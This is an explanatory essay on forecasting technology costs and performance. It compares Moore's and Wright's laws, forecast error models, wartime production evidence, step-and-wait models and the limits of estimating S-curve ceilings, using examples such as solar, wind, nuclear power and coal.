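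Solar power may soon provide a better test. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report that deployment has not yet departed significantly from exponential growth. It has to slow, however, because at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Extending the exponential fall in cost gives solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, combined with plausible deployment scenarios, gives $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer call this difference, a factor of 1.5 to 1.9, small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast. By that standard, the choice between the laws doesn't decide the solar forecast for 2050.

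For wind power, the choice between the laws makes little difference. It matters more whether the forecaster extrapolates the total cost or each part separately. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the cost of everything else in a wind farm, including installation, has not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to install. They forecast the parts separately and get a cost of $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, on the way to a floor of about $35, whereas a single falling curve for the total has no floor.

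### Would buying more lower the cost?

The choice between the laws matters to a government considering a subsidy, even when both laws give the same forecast. If production causes cost to fall, a government can buy a technology early and make it cheaper for everyone who buys later. If cost falls with time alone, the government would do better to wait. Economic models of climate policy often assume Wright's law because it lets policy change the pace of progress. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of water electrolysis, objects that the standard curve attributes the whole fall in cost to deployment and leaves out the other mechanisms behind it.

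William Nordhaus, who proposed the combined formula, also made the main statistical objection to this use of learning curves. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), he warned of major problems that few modellers had appreciated. One is that lower prices also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Another is that some progress comes from outside the industry, for example from better materials or computers, and would have happened however much the industry produced. A regression of cost on cumulative production counts both effects as learning.

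Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out his model in two equations. In the first, cost falls at a rate *a* with time and also falls with cumulative production, with a true learning exponent *b*. In the second, demand grows at a rate *d* for outside reasons and rises when the price falls, with an elasticity *ε*. (An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%.) If production grows exponentially, the exponent that an economist would measure is

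(a + b·d) / (a·ε + d).

This equals the true exponent *b* when no progress comes from outside (*a* = 0). Otherwise it can be badly wrong. The table gives three cases, each with an elasticity of 1 and outside demand growth of 0.20 a year.

| | Only time matters | Half and half | Only production matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost from time alone, a | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| True learning exponent, b | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
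| Observed fall in cost per year | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Observed growth of cumulative production | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Exponent the economist measures | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| What an extra doubling of production would do to cost | Nothing | Lower it by 11% | Lower it by 21% |

An economist would see the same historical data in all three worlds and conclude in each that doubling production lowers cost by 21%. Adding a time trend to the regression doesn't solve this, because time and cumulative production move together so closely that their effects on cost can't be separated. The same problem ruined Nordhaus's formula as a forecasting tool.

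### Evidence from the Second World War

Separating the two effects requires a period in which production changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American war production. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Battlefield needs determined what the military ordered, and a War Department board wrote in 1943 that the criterion was "not low costs but victory". Production of many weapons rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production didn't follow its usual exponential.

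Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped dramatically by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. This counts against Goddard's explanation, because if economies of scale were the cause, the labour per car should have risen as output fell.

The researchers assembled three datasets. The first covers the hours of labour per unit for aircraft, ships and Ford's wartime products. The second gives an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products, drawn partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for contracts with branches of the War Department. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the fall in cost followed cumulative production and how much followed a steady time trend.

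| Data | Series used | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 | 7% | 54% |

Time and production each account for roughly half of the fall in cost, which puts wartime industry near the middle column of the previous table. Once the researchers had allowed for both, the current level of output made almost no difference. When they left out the time trend in one version of the labour data, each doubling of cumulative production lowered labour hours by about 20%, matching the classic result from the early aircraft studies. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the version published in *The Journal of Economic History*, also finds that the two effects mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

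The war only partly separated time from production. The correlation between them still ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 within the three datasets, compared with more than 0.90 in earlier studies of the chemical industry. The evidence for an effect of production is firmest in the labour data, where the effect remains when each product has its own time trend. In the contract data, the same change makes the effect disappear, though the margin of error is wide. The answer also depends on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which the researchers had to estimate. They report that no plausible estimate raises the share of the time trend above about 70%.

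Some closer studies of single products attribute smaller productivity gains to learning. Kazuhiro Mishina examined the Seattle plant that built the B-17 bomber and found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with the M-20. Peter Thompson collected better data on the shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships and concluded that new equipment had raised workers' productivity more than practice had. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could not observe equipment or research spending for each product, so some of the effect they attribute to production may be due to these factors. Wartime factories also made large numbers of fixed designs, whereas modern solar panels and batteries change from one generation to the next.

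Some evidence from peacetime favours time over production. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites work by Christopher Magee and colleagues, who measured accumulated effort by patent counts. They found that performance kept improving exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Jeffrey Funk and Magee also documented rapid improvement in technologies that nobody was yet producing commercially, so learning by making things can't have been the main cause.

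The wartime averages combine products that differed widely. Labour hours fell steeply with experience for some aircraft and hardly at all for others. The Quartermaster Corps bought clothing and other common goods that factories had made in quantity before the war, and in the contract data the prices it paid rose as production increased. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer therefore advise governments to check a product's own history before paying to expand its production.

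## How wrong is a forecast when the curve is right?

While production keeps growing, Moore's law and Wright's law give nearly the same forecast. That forecast will still be wrong, because costs don't fall by the same percentage every year and the forecaster can only estimate the average fall. The usual size of this error determines whether a gap between two curves matters.

### The random walk with drift

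The usual way of fitting Moore's law, by regression, treats each year's deviation from the trend line as temporary: if the price is above the line this year, the forecaster expects it back on the line next year. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead. With *y* for the logarithm of cost,

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n.

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock of typical size *K*. The drift is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock has a permanent effect.

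Regression and a random walk can give different forecasts from the same data. When Nagy and colleagues used regression to forecast the cost of solar electricity from data up to 2009, their forecast dropped sharply in the first year because prices had recently risen above the trend and the forecast started from the trend line. A random walk would have started from the last price, so its forecast would have included the rise. Industry experts thought the rise was temporary, and module prices did then fall steeply. Across many technologies, however, Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short lead times.

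To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. The error then has two parts:

error = τ · (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks.

The variance of a sum of independent shocks is the sum of their variances, so the future shocks contribute τ·K². The estimated drift is an average over *m* past yearly changes, and those changes contained shocks too. An average of *m* shocks has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies this mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up to

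K² · (τ + τ²/m).

This is the earlier formula without the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3), which accounts for *K* also being an estimate. With 33 yearly changes, that factor adds only 3% to the typical error, so the solar example below leaves it out.

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 yearly changes in log cost, the drift was −0.10 and the typical shock was 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is therefore 0.82·e^(−1), or about $0.30. The variance of the forecast error is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.29, and its square root is 0.54. The forecast should therefore typically be off by a factor of e^0.54, or about 1.7.

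### When one bad year leads to another

In tests on past data, squared errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that one year of unusually slow progress tends to follow another. They let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year's change, so the shock term becomes v(this year) + θ·v(last year). Using yearly averages is enough to create some carry-over.

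With θ at 0.63, each shock eventually moves the cost by 1.63 times its initial size. For long records and long lead times, Lafond and colleagues approximate this effect by multiplying the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ = 0.63. The table applies Farmer and Lafond's exact formula to solar modules.

| Lead time | Future shocks, τ | Misestimated trend, τ²/m | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, with carry-over |
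|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 10 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 years | 20 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 33 years | 33 | 33 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

The value of θ is the least certain part of the model. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives only 0.25. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the errors they observed, so the match in overall size between predicted and observed errors proves little. It is more impressive that this single value fit the errors well at almost every lead time from one to 20 years.

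Wright's law has the same error formula as Moore's law if cumulative production grows at a constant rate. Lafond and colleagues showed that uneven growth in past production would reduce the error, because it makes the estimate of the learning exponent more precise. This makes little difference for solar modules. With the group's later data and lower estimates of carry-over, the typical ten-year error is a factor of 1.8 under Wright's law and 1.9 under Moore's.

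### Fifty-three technologies on one scale

These results come from hindcasts of 53 technologies, from milk to DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and the typical shock from six years of data at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

Comparing forecast errors across such different products requires a common scale. Milk's typical yearly cost shock is 2%, so missing its cost by a factor of two would be extraordinary. For DNA sequencing, an ordinary year's shock can cause an error that large. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's own *K* and then by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that lead time. If the model is right, the scaled errors should all follow the same distribution, regardless of product or lead time. That distribution is Student's t, a bell curve with thick tails that account for estimating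 *K* from so few years of data.

The errors did collapse onto that distribution. To check whether chance could explain the remaining differences, the researchers simulated 10,000 datasets with the same structure. The real data deviated from the curve no more than expected by chance when θ was 0.63, but significantly more when it was 0.25. Forecasts based on longer records also had smaller errors, about as the formula predicts, up to the 16 yearly changes the researchers tested in detail. This suggests that the trends were fairly stable, since old data would otherwise have made the forecasts worse.

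There are two reasons to expect larger errors in practice. At lead times beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond also used hindsight to select the technologies. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They judged this on each complete series, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster with only the first six years of data can't tell which technologies will keep improving.

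### Solar costs, forecast and actual

Later data on solar modules provide a test of Farmer and Lafond's forecast. Their parameters give a price of $0.30 per watt for 2023, with a 95% range from $0.07 to $1.29, all in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, which is about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was about 30% too high, roughly a third of the typical error.

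That is a good result for the central forecast, but it hardly tests the error range, because a price that stayed at $0.82 for the whole decade would also have been within the range. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The forecast by Nagy and colleagues is harder to score because it concerns electricity from residential systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the expected error, not confidence limits, so an outcome slightly outside them would not be surprising. By their rule of thumb, electricity from industrial-scale plants costs about two-thirds as much, so the equivalent forecast for 2020 is about 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8.

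Electricity from new utility-scale plants cost an average of about 5.7 cents in 2020, according to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2020*. The forecast was about 30% too low, partly because of inflation since 2009. Residential costs ranged from about 6 cents in the cheapest large markets to more than 20 in the most expensive, so the forecast was accurate for some countries and far too low for others.

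Much of the variation in solar costs between countries is unrelated to technological progress. Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute about half of it to how much electricity a panel yields in each country, which depends largely on sunshine, and another quarter to the cost of capital. A forecast of "the cost of solar electricity" therefore needs to specify the type of system and the place as well as the year.

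### Fitted curves against expert judgment

Asking experts is the main alternative to fitting a curve. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests both methods on six energy technologies. It compares actual 2019 costs with probability ranges that experts had given in earlier years and with forecasts generated from Moore's and Wright's laws as of past dates. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer. For 2030 costs, the experts' ranges are generally narrower than the models', so the experts still appear too confident.

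Both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. The main weakness of the test is that the technologies may share this cause. The researchers acknowledge in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they studied a single period and a group of correlated technologies. If one wave of policy made all six cheaper, the results are closer to one observation than to six. The bias is the opposite of the one Farmer and Lafond found at long lead times, so neither bias gives forecasters a reliable correction.

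Experts remain useful where a technology is too new to have a record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method for estimating a learning rate from experts' answers about how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. In tests on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the method's projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

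### Pricing the energy transition

These error ranges matter for policy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied the method to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water and electricity. They used Wright's law to forecast costs separately for three deployment scenarios, and simulated many possible cost paths to estimate the total cost of the world's energy system up to 2070. Replacing fossil fuels by around 2050 had about an 80% chance of being cheaper than keeping them. The expected saving was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and $5 trillion at 5%, before counting any climate benefit.

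The individual forecasts are far less certain than that conclusion. In the fast scenario, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 runs from $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. Repeating the calculations with Moore's law gave qualitatively similar results, so the conclusion also holds under that curve.

Earlier models had done much worse. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 scenarios from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform international climate reports. On average, the scenarios projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6% a year. The cost fell by 15% a year, which left it at about a fifth of its starting level rather than the three-quarters or so implied by the average scenario. Many of these models limited how fast deployment could grow and set a floor below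 which costs could not fall. Solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for such floors and did not include them in their own forecasts.

Treating each technology as a single learning curve is the most questionable part of their method. *The structure of technological learning* finds that dividing up the learning for electrolysers in different but defensible ways, such as by region or by component, gives materially different costs even with the same learning rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer's wind forecast, which includes a cost floor, is another example. Farmer worked on both studies, and the later one describes its wind results as materially different from those of simpler learning curves. For solar, the simple curve performs about as well as the detailed one.

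Newer scenarios are closer to the statistical forecasts. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts for 2040 with about 570 scenarios from 13 models and found that 85% of the solar scenarios were above their median forecast. Many scenarios had started from a cost that was already out of date. With corrected starting values, most agreed with the median forecast, so the disagreement came mainly from the starting values and not from the shape of the curve.

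### When a ceiling outgrows the noise

A cost floor and a logistic curve are two descriptions of the same thing. If performance per dollar follows the logistic y = L/(1 + a·e^(−kt)), then the cost of one unit of performance is

1/y = 1/L + (a/L)·e^(−kt),

which is a fixed part that never falls plus a part that falls exponentially. The share of the ceiling already reached equals the share of today's cost that is fixed. An exponential forecast misses the fixed part, and its gap from the true curve grows until it exceeds the forecast's own typical error.

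The next table shows when that happens for two technologies, both with carry-over of 0.63. For solar modules, it uses the parameters above. The other, faster technology is the earlier worked example, which improves at 0.35 a year and has ten yearly changes on record. Its typical shock of 29% comes from a line fitted by Farmer and Lafond, who found that rapid improvement usually comes with large fluctuations. The line puts the shock at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement.

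| Share of today's cost that is fixed | Solar modules | Faster technology |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 55 years | 17 years |
| 20% | about 35 years | 11 years |
| 50% | about 25 years | 8 years |

When half of the cost is fixed, the yearly improvement has already fallen to half its original rate, but shocks this large could still make the slowdown look like a run of bad years. The table also assumes that the ceiling is known. Forecasters have to estimate it, and *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of doing so.

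For a technology like solar modules, even a substantial floor has less effect than ordinary forecast error for decades. The choice between an exponential and a logistic matters much sooner when progress is both fast and smooth. If the faster technology had yearly shocks of 10% instead of 29%, the gap in the first row would exceed the error after about eight years instead of 17.

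## Do technologies improve along exponentials, S-curves or steps?

Researchers have found exponentials, S-curves and steps in records of past performance, such as the light a lamp gives per watt or the data a disk holds per square inch. They have sometimes found different shapes for the same technology, though such records ought to show whether exponentials or S-curves are more common.

### When to abandon a technology

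Richard Foster, a director of the consultancy McKinsey, popularized the S-curve among managers with his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He plotted performance against the effort spent on improving it rather than time. Progress is slow while engineers learn a technology, speeds up once they have solved the early problems, and slows again near a limit. Foster advised firms to move to a newer technology when each extra dollar of research brought less improvement than the last, even if the newer technology still performed worse, because its curve would end higher.

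This advice only works if the firm can tell a limit from a temporary slowdown. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School checked it against the history of disk drives in two 1992 papers. Some manufacturers decided that the ferrite heads that read and wrote their disks were close to a limit, and switched to a newer type. Others kept ferrite heads and later stored far more data per square inch than the first group had thought possible. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* notes that the flattening was specific to the firm, and that Rebecca Henderson found the same in 1995 for optical photolithography, the process that prints circuits on chips, where the apparent flattening did not last.

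Christensen's second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), narrows Foster's claim about attackers. New firms had an advantage when an innovation changed how the parts of a drive fitted together, but not when it improved a single part. Smaller drives, for example, sold first to makers of new, smaller computers, and looked like a step backwards on a chart of capacity alone because they held less data than the large ones.

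### Long waits and sudden jumps

In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve doctrine on 14 technologies from four markets. They found long periods without improvement followed by sharp jumps, rather than the single S the doctrine predicts for each technology. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once and others never did, although the doctrine predicts that a new technology overtakes the old one once. A manager who mistakes a plateau for the top of an S-curve can give up on a technology too early. Gas-discharge lamps, an example Sood and Tellis gave later, stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then regained the lead after almost 20 years.

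Those findings led to a forecasting model called Step And Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested it against the usual curves. In the model, performance stays flat until the next jump. The model treats the size of each jump and the wait before it as random, and estimates their averages partly from the technology's own history and partly from the other technologies. It can therefore forecast a technology with few or no recorded jumps.

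The data cover 25 technologies in six markets, from car batteries to computer monitors. For each year, the researchers recorded the best performance of any product on sale. They held back the last five years, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them with each model, starting from the last known value. The table gives median errors, converted from logarithms into factors. The last column adds information such as the year of a technology's introduction and the number of its competitors. The Bass model is an S-curve designed to describe how new products spread.

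| Model | Assumed path | Error, performance data only | Error, with added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Steps | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| No change | Flat line | 1.27 | – |
| Logistic | S-curve | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| Bass | S-curve | 1.32 | 1.75 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Exponential | Constant percentage growth | 1.57 | 1.35 |

Step And Wait did best, but a forecast of no change also beat every smooth curve. The test favored forecasts of no change. For 11 of the 25 technologies, Step And Wait's average wait between jumps is more than five years, so a flat line had a good chance of being right for the whole test period. Step And Wait came first or tied for first on ten technologies, and on five of those its error was zero because it forecast no jump and none came. Every model missed the big improvement in LED lighting by a factor of three or more.

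Over longer periods, a staircase with random steps has an exponential trend. Sood and colleagues calculate each technology's long-run growth rate by dividing the average size of its steps, in logarithms, by the average wait between them. Their model's forecasts therefore differ from an exponential's mainly over the next few years.

### Exponentials at very different speeds

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, reached a different conclusion from 28 "technological domains". A domain covers all the devices that perform one function using one body of knowledge, such as storing data magnetically. In every domain, a straight line fitted the logarithm of performance with an R² above 0.7. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.)

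Growth rates differed greatly among the original 28 domains. The slowest was electric motors' power per kilogram, which grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.031 a year and so doubled about every 22 years. The fastest was optical telecommunication per dollar, which grew at a rate of 0.65 and so nearly doubled every year. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains the data for these domains and two more.

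People often say "exponential" when they mean "fast", but slow growth can be exponential too. In Triulzi and Magee's data, the energy that batteries store per kilogram grew only about 7% a year from 1970 to 2004, but it fit an exponential well, with an R² of 0.95. Yet the book *The Second Machine Age*, quoted in MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, says that batteries haven't improved exponentially because they are chemical rather than digital devices.

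However, a high R² is weak evidence for any particular shape, because almost any series that rises a lot will have one. Performance that stays flat for half the record, jumps once and stays flat again has an R² of 0.75, whatever the size of the jump. A noise-free logistic followed from 1% to 90% of its ceiling has an R² of about 0.95, even though its growth has almost stopped by the end. Many of the series are also short, with as few as five points. Magee and colleagues write that even the best fits are imperfect, and suggest treating the exponential as a foundation for more complex but nearly exponential models.

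The longest records in information technology show faster-than-exponential growth. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six trends in storing, transmitting and processing information, most going back to the nineteenth century. They rejected the exponential for all six because the doubling times had become shorter.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

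Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of Moore's law. Sood and colleagues tested a fixed rate, a doubling every 18 months, and concluded that the law doesn't generalise. Magee and colleagues tested the general form, which allows each technology its own rate. The two datasets agree almost exactly on magnetic storage.

| Technology | Average step | Average wait, years | Growth rate, Sood and colleagues | Growth rate, Triulzi and Magee |
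|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic storage | ×1.4 | 1.3 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Wireless data | ×6.2 | 2.7 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Optical storage | ×3.6 | 10.8 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| LED lighting | ×1.4 | 3.6 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Incandescent lighting | ×1.1 | 19.7 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Magnetic storage looks exponential when plotted over decades because it improves in small steps every 15 months, while incandescent lighting looks like a staircase because its steps come about 20 years apart. The larger differences between the growth rates come partly from the choice of measure. For LEDs, Sood and colleagues used light per watt, which physics limits to 683 lumens, while Triulzi and Magee used light per lamp, which manufacturers can also raise by building a more powerful lamp.

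The two groups also treated years without improvement differently. Sood and colleagues carried the previous best performance forward through those years. Triulzi and Magee fitted only the record-breaking points, which leaves out most of the flat stretches and brings the steps closer to a straight line. Yearly data are better for predicting whether performance will change by next year, while records are better for predicting how much it will have improved in 30 years.

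The remaining difference is between tracking one design and tracking the function it serves. Suppose three designs of a storage device each improve along a logistic curve with a growth constant of 0.6 a year. Each design after the first has ten times the ceiling of its predecessor and reaches half its ceiling ten years after its predecessor did the same.

| Year | Design A | Design B | Design C | Best available |
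|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 15 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 25 | 10 | 95 | 47 | 95 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 953 | 953 |

Although each design follows an S-curve, the best available performance rises a hundredfold between years 10 and 30, a continuous growth rate of 0.23 a year. This growth is close to exponential, as a straight line fits the logarithm of performance with an R² of 0.98. Someone who checks every five years will see steps, because performance grows by a factor of 1.9 in one interval and 5.2 in the next. Where the designs work side by side, as cables in a network do, their total capacity grows more evenly, by a factor of 2.4 to 4.3 in each five-year interval up to year 30.

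The long-run growth rate depends only on how many times higher each new ceiling is and how often a new design arrives. Here the rate is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, divided by ten years. An exponential forecast for this device is therefore a forecast that a fourth design will arrive on time with a ceiling of 10,000. If that design takes twice as long to arrive, the growth rate halves. If it never arrives, the best available performance stays at 1,000, much as the top speed of aircraft levelled off when nobody paid for the next kind of engine. If the intervals between new designs keep getting shorter, growth becomes superexponential.

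In year 15, an engineer working on design A could fit a logistic, forecast a ceiling of 10 and be exactly right about design A. By year 35, that number would be wrong by a factor of 95 as a forecast of the best storage available. The error comes from what the forecaster chose to track rather than from the choice of curve, because the logistic is fitted to data from one design and the exponential to data from the best design available at each time. The 2014 working-paper version of Magee and colleagues' study makes a similar distinction: Moore's law suits data from various designs, while curves based on cumulative production may suit a single design made in one factory.

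### Technologies that leave no long record

All these comparisons depend on which technologies have data. Triulzi and Magee chose sources with long, credible series, and a technology that firms abandoned after five years doesn't produce one. The measured domains cover less than 15% of US patents, according to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, and researchers have rarely measured progress in large fields such as software and clinical medicine. That study uses patent citations to fill in the missing growth rates, with estimates for 1,757 domains, but it can't test the shape of the curve because its method assumes that every domain improves exponentially.

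Fitting a curve only to record-breaking points adds bias, because a record can never get worse. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) traced the cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States from 1882 to 2006. The cost of building a plant, per unit of capacity, fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. An analyst who kept only record lows would discard the two decades of rising cost.

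The other parts of the cost followed different paths. The first coal plants turned less than 3% of the energy in their fuel into electricity. By 1960 the average plant managed about 33%, and it has stayed between 32% and 34% since. An exponential through those two values would have passed 100% in the mid-1990s, which is impossible. McNerney and colleagues attribute the plateau to two limits. The steam cycle in current designs could convert at most about 46% of the energy, and losses in the boiler, turbine and generator reduce that by a factor of about 0.7, to 32%. Some American plants reached 40% in the 1960s, and average efficiency in Europe and Japan kept rising, so 32% is not a hard ceiling. American utilities seem to have stopped improving efficiency when the extra cost of a better plant would have exceeded the savings on fuel.

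The price of coal has fluctuated for more than a century without a trend. McNerney and colleagues expect this of any traded commodity, because buyers who could predict a rise or fall would trade on it until the opportunity disappeared. Once efficiency stopped improving, the coal price set a fluctuating floor under the cost of electricity. A single technology therefore combined an S-curve, a cost that fell and then rose, and a random walk, and no one curve fitted to the total cost could have represented all three.

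Farmer and Lafond dropped nuclear power, among other technologies, because its costs had not fallen. In 2010, Arnulf Grubler found that reactors in France became more expensive to build as the country gained experience, even though one state-owned utility was building standard designs in large numbers. He called this "negative learning". In Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), Farmer treats such a record as a guide to the future and advises students against becoming nuclear engineers.

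A larger sample makes that extrapolation less reliable. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs had risen rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in many other countries, and had fallen in South Korea. A forecaster would have concluded from the American data alone that reactors always become more expensive, but would have fitted a learning curve to the Korean data alone.

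## Can a ceiling be estimated before growth slows?

Forecasters need to know where an S-curve levels off to use it for a long-range forecast. For a new technology, they usually estimate this ceiling from the same data as the rest of the curve. Early measurements are enough to estimate the initial growth rate fairly well, but they barely constrain the ceiling.

On a logistic, today's percentage growth rate *g* is k(1 − y/L), where *k* is the initial growth rate, *y* today's level and *L* the ceiling. Solving for the ceiling gives

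L = y / (1 − g/k).

The estimate depends on how far *g* has fallen below *k*, and early on that gap is very small. In the first section's worked example, *k* is 0.35 a year and the yearly shocks are 10%. Averaging growth over ten years leaves an error of about 0.03 in *g* (0.10 divided by the square root of ten). The table shows how an error of that size changes the estimated ceiling, given as a multiple of today's level. It assumes that the forecaster knows *k* exactly, which is optimistic.

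| Share of ceiling reached | True growth rate | True ceiling | Estimate if g is 0.03 too low | Estimate if g is 0.03 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 20 | 7.4 | No ceiling |
| 20% | 0.28 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 0.07 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by less than the error in measuring it. A reading slightly too high puts the measured rate above *k*, and then no finite ceiling fits. Halfway to the ceiling, the same error changes the estimated ceiling by at most about 20%.

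Sandberg and colleagues cite work by Aidan Daly and others that calculated how strongly each constant affects the data. Before the inflection point, the data depend on the growth rate and barely on the ceiling, and afterwards the reverse is true. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem, in *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, added slight noise to a logistic epidemic 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time. They concluded that even in these ideal conditions, a good fit so far does not imply an accurate forecast.

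Passing the inflection point doesn't show which type of curve growth is following. The ceiling is twice the level at that point on a logistic curve and about 2.7 times that level on a Gompertz curve.

### Looking up the error

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), by Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker, reports some 35,000 logistic fits to simulated data. Its tables show how the error in each fitted constant depends on the noise in the data and the share of the curve observed. Modis and Debecker's rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and the error on each point is below 10%, the fit gives the ceiling to within 20% with 90% confidence.

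Modis later applied the tables to energy data, in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024), using figures up to May 2018.

| Series | Share of curve observed | Error in ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| US oil from standard wells | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |

The series differ in noise as well as in coverage, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The first one still looks surprisingly precise for data that stop well short of the inflection point. A figure that Debecker and Modis reproduce in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (2020) gives a better idea of the difficulty. It plots fits to the first 20% of a simulated curve, and a growth rate 10% lower goes with a ceiling up to twice as high. (They go on to suggest that slowing an epidemic may increase its final size.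 But a trade-off between two estimates in simulated fits is no evidence of a trade-off between the real quantities.)

The tables have two weaknesses as a guide to real forecasts. All the simulated data came from logistic curves, so the errors don't account for the chance that the true curve has another shape. To look up the error, a forecaster also has to know what share of the curve the data cover, which depends on the ceiling. If the estimated ceiling is far too low, the forecaster will also look in the wrong row.

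Modis forecast with 95% confidence that oil output from fracking would peak within a year and a half of February 2021, but it was still rising in 2023 and 2024. Modis's forecast for all US oil in 2025 works out to about 8 million barrels a day, while actual production was above 13 million.

Such errors tend to be underestimates. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis warns that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates tend towards twice the current level, and advise treating them as lower bounds unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly.

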